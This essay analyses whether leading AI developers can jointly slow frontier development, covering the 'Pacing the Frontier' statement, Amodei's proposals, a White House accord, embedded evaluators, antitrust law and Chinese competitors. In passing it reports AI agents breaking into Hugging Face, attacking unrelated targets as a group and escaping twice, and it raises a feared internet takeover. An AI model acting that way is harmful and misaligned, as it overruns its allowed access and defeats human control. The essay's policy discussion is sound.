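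This comparison could easily mislead. A developer that cuts its testing by a month releases its model a month earlier, which makes its lead look a month longer. Short tests would then coincide with long leads, even if the developer had cut them because it feared a close rival. Developers also act on what they believe about rivals' unreleased models, so the gap between public scores may not be the one that influenced the decision.

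A rival's surprise release could help show whether a narrow lead makes developers less careful. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on June 30, and a competitor unexpectedly matches its best public model on June 1. If the developer then moves its release up to June 10 and drops the last three weeks of tests, the rival's release probably caused the change. If developers repeatedly do this after surprises but not at other times, that would be strong evidence that a narrow lead has this effect.

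Researchers would also need to know what the testers did, because automated tests can cover more in a week than people once could in a month. Useful measures would include hours of expert work, the number of outside groups with access and the number of problems still unresolved at release. Researchers should record whether the developer was ahead or behind, since the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han suggests that leaders and followers may respond in opposite ways.

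The number of releases needed to detect an effect of lead on testing time is manageable. Suppose each extra month of lead adds a week of testing, leads typically vary by a month and a half, and testing time varies by three weeks for unrelated reasons. About 37 releases would then give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The leading developers together may release that many models in a couple of years, though no single company does.

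Developers already have most of these records but rarely publish them. An outside evaluator working inside a company could note the company's planned release date and list of tests before a rival's launch, then check afterward whether either had changed. The findings would reveal little about how the company trains its models, so they should be easier to publish than most of what METR saw at Anthropic.

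## Whether close competitors can agree to slow down

During 2026, the heads of the leading AI developers repeatedly said they would slow down if their rivals did too. By early December they had agreed to audit their safety controls, but not to limit how fast they develop new models. Parity makes such a limit easier to accept, because no developer would give up much of a lead, but it also means that more developers have to agree.

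### From Davos to "Pacing the Frontier"

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei both said they would prefer a pause if all their competitors paused too. These statements don't commit anyone to a pause until someone works out who has to pause and how each company would know that the others had.

Anthropic addressed those questions in June, in a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute (Quartz (2026)). They warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors without human involvement, which they called full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", as quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*.

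*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) goes through the conditions that the post also set for a pause. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thought that a unilateral pause would only change which company led.

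On July 28, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signature list made that day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). A week later the statement had more than 1,300, according to a congressman's endorsement (Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). Axios reported that Amodei had signed and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

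The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026)). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026)). People who disagreed about whether a slowdown was already necessary could therefore sign the same text.

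### Amodei's September proposal

By September 12, Amodei thought the time had come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had acted as a group, attacking targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

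He used "pacing" to mean that training would continue, but companies would have enough time to make their models safe and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

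He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

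Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk wrote "Dario is right." *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Hassabis and Nadella agreed too. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

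President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China and on September 14 called its premise a "sick conspiracy". According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the idea by September 17.

The quick agreement is less impressive than it looks because admitting evaluators was the easy part, which any developer can do without waiting for a rival. The second step is the step that would slow the race, but Amodei's outline of it contained no figure for how fast was too fast. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models ten days after the essay, and without a defined pace, nobody could say whether those releases exceeded it.

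### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. The executives were Amodei, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

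- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

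The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

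Huang signed the accord less than three weeks after opposing a slowdown, which suggests that the accord is far from being one. The audits could still prevent accidents. But in Gan's model, safety requirements lose much of their value without a common limit on speed, because racing developers respond to the lower danger by going faster.

The accord has had some effect, though it is hard to separate from what companies were already doing. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it had promised to do that before the accord. In November, Amodei credited the accord with advocating similar steps across the industry, but he still asked for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. His request for the speed limit and pacing suggests that he did not expect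 the companies' regular meetings to produce them.

The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei still wants development to slow down, but that is a more limited goal than the pause Anthropic had considered in June.

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused because, according to Felstead, they weren't confident that others would follow.

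Rivals have cooperated more easily when the burden fell on someone else. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to stop Chinese developers from copying their models, through a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). This protects each company's lead over outsiders without requiring any of them to give anything up.

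### Checking a rival's research

Developers can see when a rival releases a model, but under an agreement to slow down they would also need to know what the rival was training internally, how much computing power it was using and how much of its research was being done by AI. They can't check these things themselves without learning each other's secrets.

An embedded evaluator could examine a developer's training records and tell the other companies only whether the developer had stayed within the agreed limit. Sharing one evaluator would also reduce the number of inspections. If eight developers each inspected the other seven, there would be 56 inspections, while a single shared evaluator would need to do only eight.

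Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that this would work. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator such as METR can't fine anyone, and a company can limit what the evaluator sees, as Anthropic did when it dropped one of METR's planned checks.

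Penalties may matter less in a pact between rivals than in bank regulation. In the conditions that Fudenberg and Koh derive, a developer holds back because its rivals would start racing again if it cheated. This requires an evaluator with guaranteed access and the right to tell rivals about a breach. The threat won't deter a developer that can gain a decisive lead before anyone responds, so government enforcement would still be useful. The US government already has some power of this kind. According to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June.

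When competitors are nearly level, evaluators need to detect breaches of an agreement quickly. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, while Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI in mid-November was about six weeks. An evaluator working at that pace might report a breach only after it had allowed the trailing company to overtake the leader. Permanent evaluators who already know a company's systems should notice a breach much sooner, which is a good reason for Amodei to have put them first.

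Checking developers in China would be much harder. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes Anthropic's June proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. The White House and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help both sides avoid misunderstandings after an accident, but it wouldn't let either inspect the other's laboratories.

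### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause has the form of an agreement to stop developing and selling products.

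Felstead warns that safety might not be an adequate defense even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of antitrust law. A court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product, but a company that lost would owe three times the damages.

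The legal risk depends on how developers arrange a pause. Under a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and the others then pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, more if each signs a contract with the same auditor, and the most if they sign a formal agreement with one another. Notification, verification and consequences for cheating make a pause credible, but a court would also look for them as proof of an agreement.

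On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that Amodei's essay and the other leaders' replies amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers did not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

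The claim looks weak, because the replies contained no terms and the companies went on releasing models. American law also lets companies watch their rivals and match what they do, provided they don't agree to do so. Developers could slow down this way, but they would have to see each other's internal progress, and agreeing to share that information could itself lead to a lawsuit.

Lawyers and executives disagree about how much protection from antitrust law developers need in order to cooperate. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise finds that several existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. They may all be right about different kinds of cooperation,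 since work on shared tests is much safer legally than an agreement about when to release models.

The government has not been sympathetic to AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions. In September, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown by the time Law360 published *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated the need for special protection as an open question.

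A law specifying when every developer must stop would remove most of the legal obstacle, because obeying a legal requirement isn't a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. It would also fit Amodei's November proposals. Removing the obstacle therefore depends largely on politics. If an administration refuses both an exemption and new rules, developers have only informal restraint.

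Convergence is part of the reason antitrust law is an obstacle. A company with a two-year lead can slow down on its own without violating the Sherman Act. Developers need an agreement because their rivals are close, and the more interchangeable their products are, the more an agreement to delay them resembles an ordinary cartel.

### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement between American companies would leave out Chinese developers, who are probably four to eight months behind. Trump objected that a slowdown would give them an advantage, and many people share that view.

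If the American developers are six months ahead and halve their speed while the Chinese developers carry on as before, the Chinese developers catch up after twelve months. In that time the Americans make progress that would normally take six months, so safety researchers gain six months. If the Americans stop completely, the Chinese developers catch up after six months, and the gain is again six months. However much the Americans slow down, the time they gain before losing their lead equals the length of the lead.

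If the Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, the Americans could gain that much time by agreeing to slow down. That is useful, but much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. To gain a year or two, the Americans would have to let the Chinese developers overtake them, bring those developers into the agreement or slow them down.

Chinese developers might slow down without an agreement if American developers did, because part of their progress comes from copying American models. If halving the pace of American models reduced Chinese developers' speed by a fifth, they would take 20 months to catch up, rather than 12 at full speed, and safety researchers would gain 10 months. *America First*, an essay prompted by the July statement, asks whether the United States could pace AI development alone for this kind of reason. The argument that an agreement with China is necessary assumes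 that China would otherwise overtake the United States.

Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with tighter controls on chips. Anthropic argues that democracies have a large advantage in computing power and must not make it easier for China to catch up. In November, Amodei added that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and supports the three bills Amodei wants Congress to pass. The third step of the plan, as Amodei described it in November, combines coordination with China and continued export controls. But these two aims work against each other, because a country denied chips has less reason to trust the same government's offer of a joint slowdown.

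Open-weight models add another difficulty, because nobody can withdraw a model's weights once a developer has published them. A later agreement therefore can't cover models that are already available. But those models are behind the frontier, so they limit how long a slowdown can last more than they undermine its first months.

When the companies in an agreement to slow down are level with each other, each gives up little by joining. But if companies outside it are nearly level too, the agreement can't last long without them. In early September, six other companies were within about six months of Anthropic and OpenAI, and three of them were Chinese.

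### What investors expect

Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when Amodei published his essay. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the company was telling investors that it might eventually compete for a market worth $30 trillion. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but thinks it can't be reconciled with the company's interests, and he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. If a slowdown lasted for years, investors who paid for rapid growth could sell their shares or refuse to fund the next data center, and Anthropic would still owe most of its payments for chips.

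Amodei replies that developers who slow down together don't sacrifice any commercial advantage. This is plausible when they are closely matched. A joint slowdown would leave their market shares roughly unchanged, and customers would keep paying for existing models. Developers would also spend less on training and might feel less pressure to cut prices. Investors who own parts of several rivals, as Google does through its stake in Anthropic, would lose even less than others.

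A slowdown would be acceptable to investors if developers earned more by holding back together than by competing. But the extra profit would also make others suspicious, because it would give developers a reason to prolong the slowdown after safety research had caught up. An outside body would therefore have to decide when it should end.

### Whether a slowdown would protect incumbents

Many critics suspect that this is the purpose. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) says that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat", and the Trump administration used the same image in October. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse", but accepts that developers should be able to hold properly structured safety talks.

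A limit on the frontier alone would do little to protect the leaders, because it would stop them from pulling away while smaller companies caught up. A company with a big lead would therefore normally oppose it. The criticism that rules protect the leaders is stronger for audits and other fixed costs. If the required audits cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, but a start-up with $100 million in revenue would pay 50%.

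A rule could avoid most of this by applying only to models near the frontier, which few start-ups can afford to train. Private meetings between the leading developers are harder to make safe, because companies that discuss release dates can easily move on to prices, and the customers who would pay more aren't there. Having a government official or independent evaluator at every meeting and publishing the minutes would reduce this risk, as would limiting any antitrust exemption to listed safety topics.

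### Whether developers could stop by themselves

The AI Daily Brief collected another common objection to the July statement, that the signatories were asking Washington to stop work their own companies could have stopped. OpenAI has shown that a company can pause its own work. It paused some training after the July break-ins and, according to Fortune, paused again in late September when its agents escaped a second time.

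Those pauses followed accidents and were short. A developer can stop for a few weeks without losing much ground, and in November Anthropic chose to delay its next training run by at least six weeks. But if a company stopped for a year while several rivals a month or two behind kept going, it would lose its lead and much of its influence. In Gan's scenario, one developer's restraint improves safety only about a quarter as much as a common rule does.

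The critics are right that developers could do much more before anyone else agrees. Each could publish the conditions under which it would slow down, let evaluators confirm when it had done so, and say how long it would wait for others to follow. None of this needs an antitrust exemption, and rivals would learn more from it than from another statement that everyone should slow down together.
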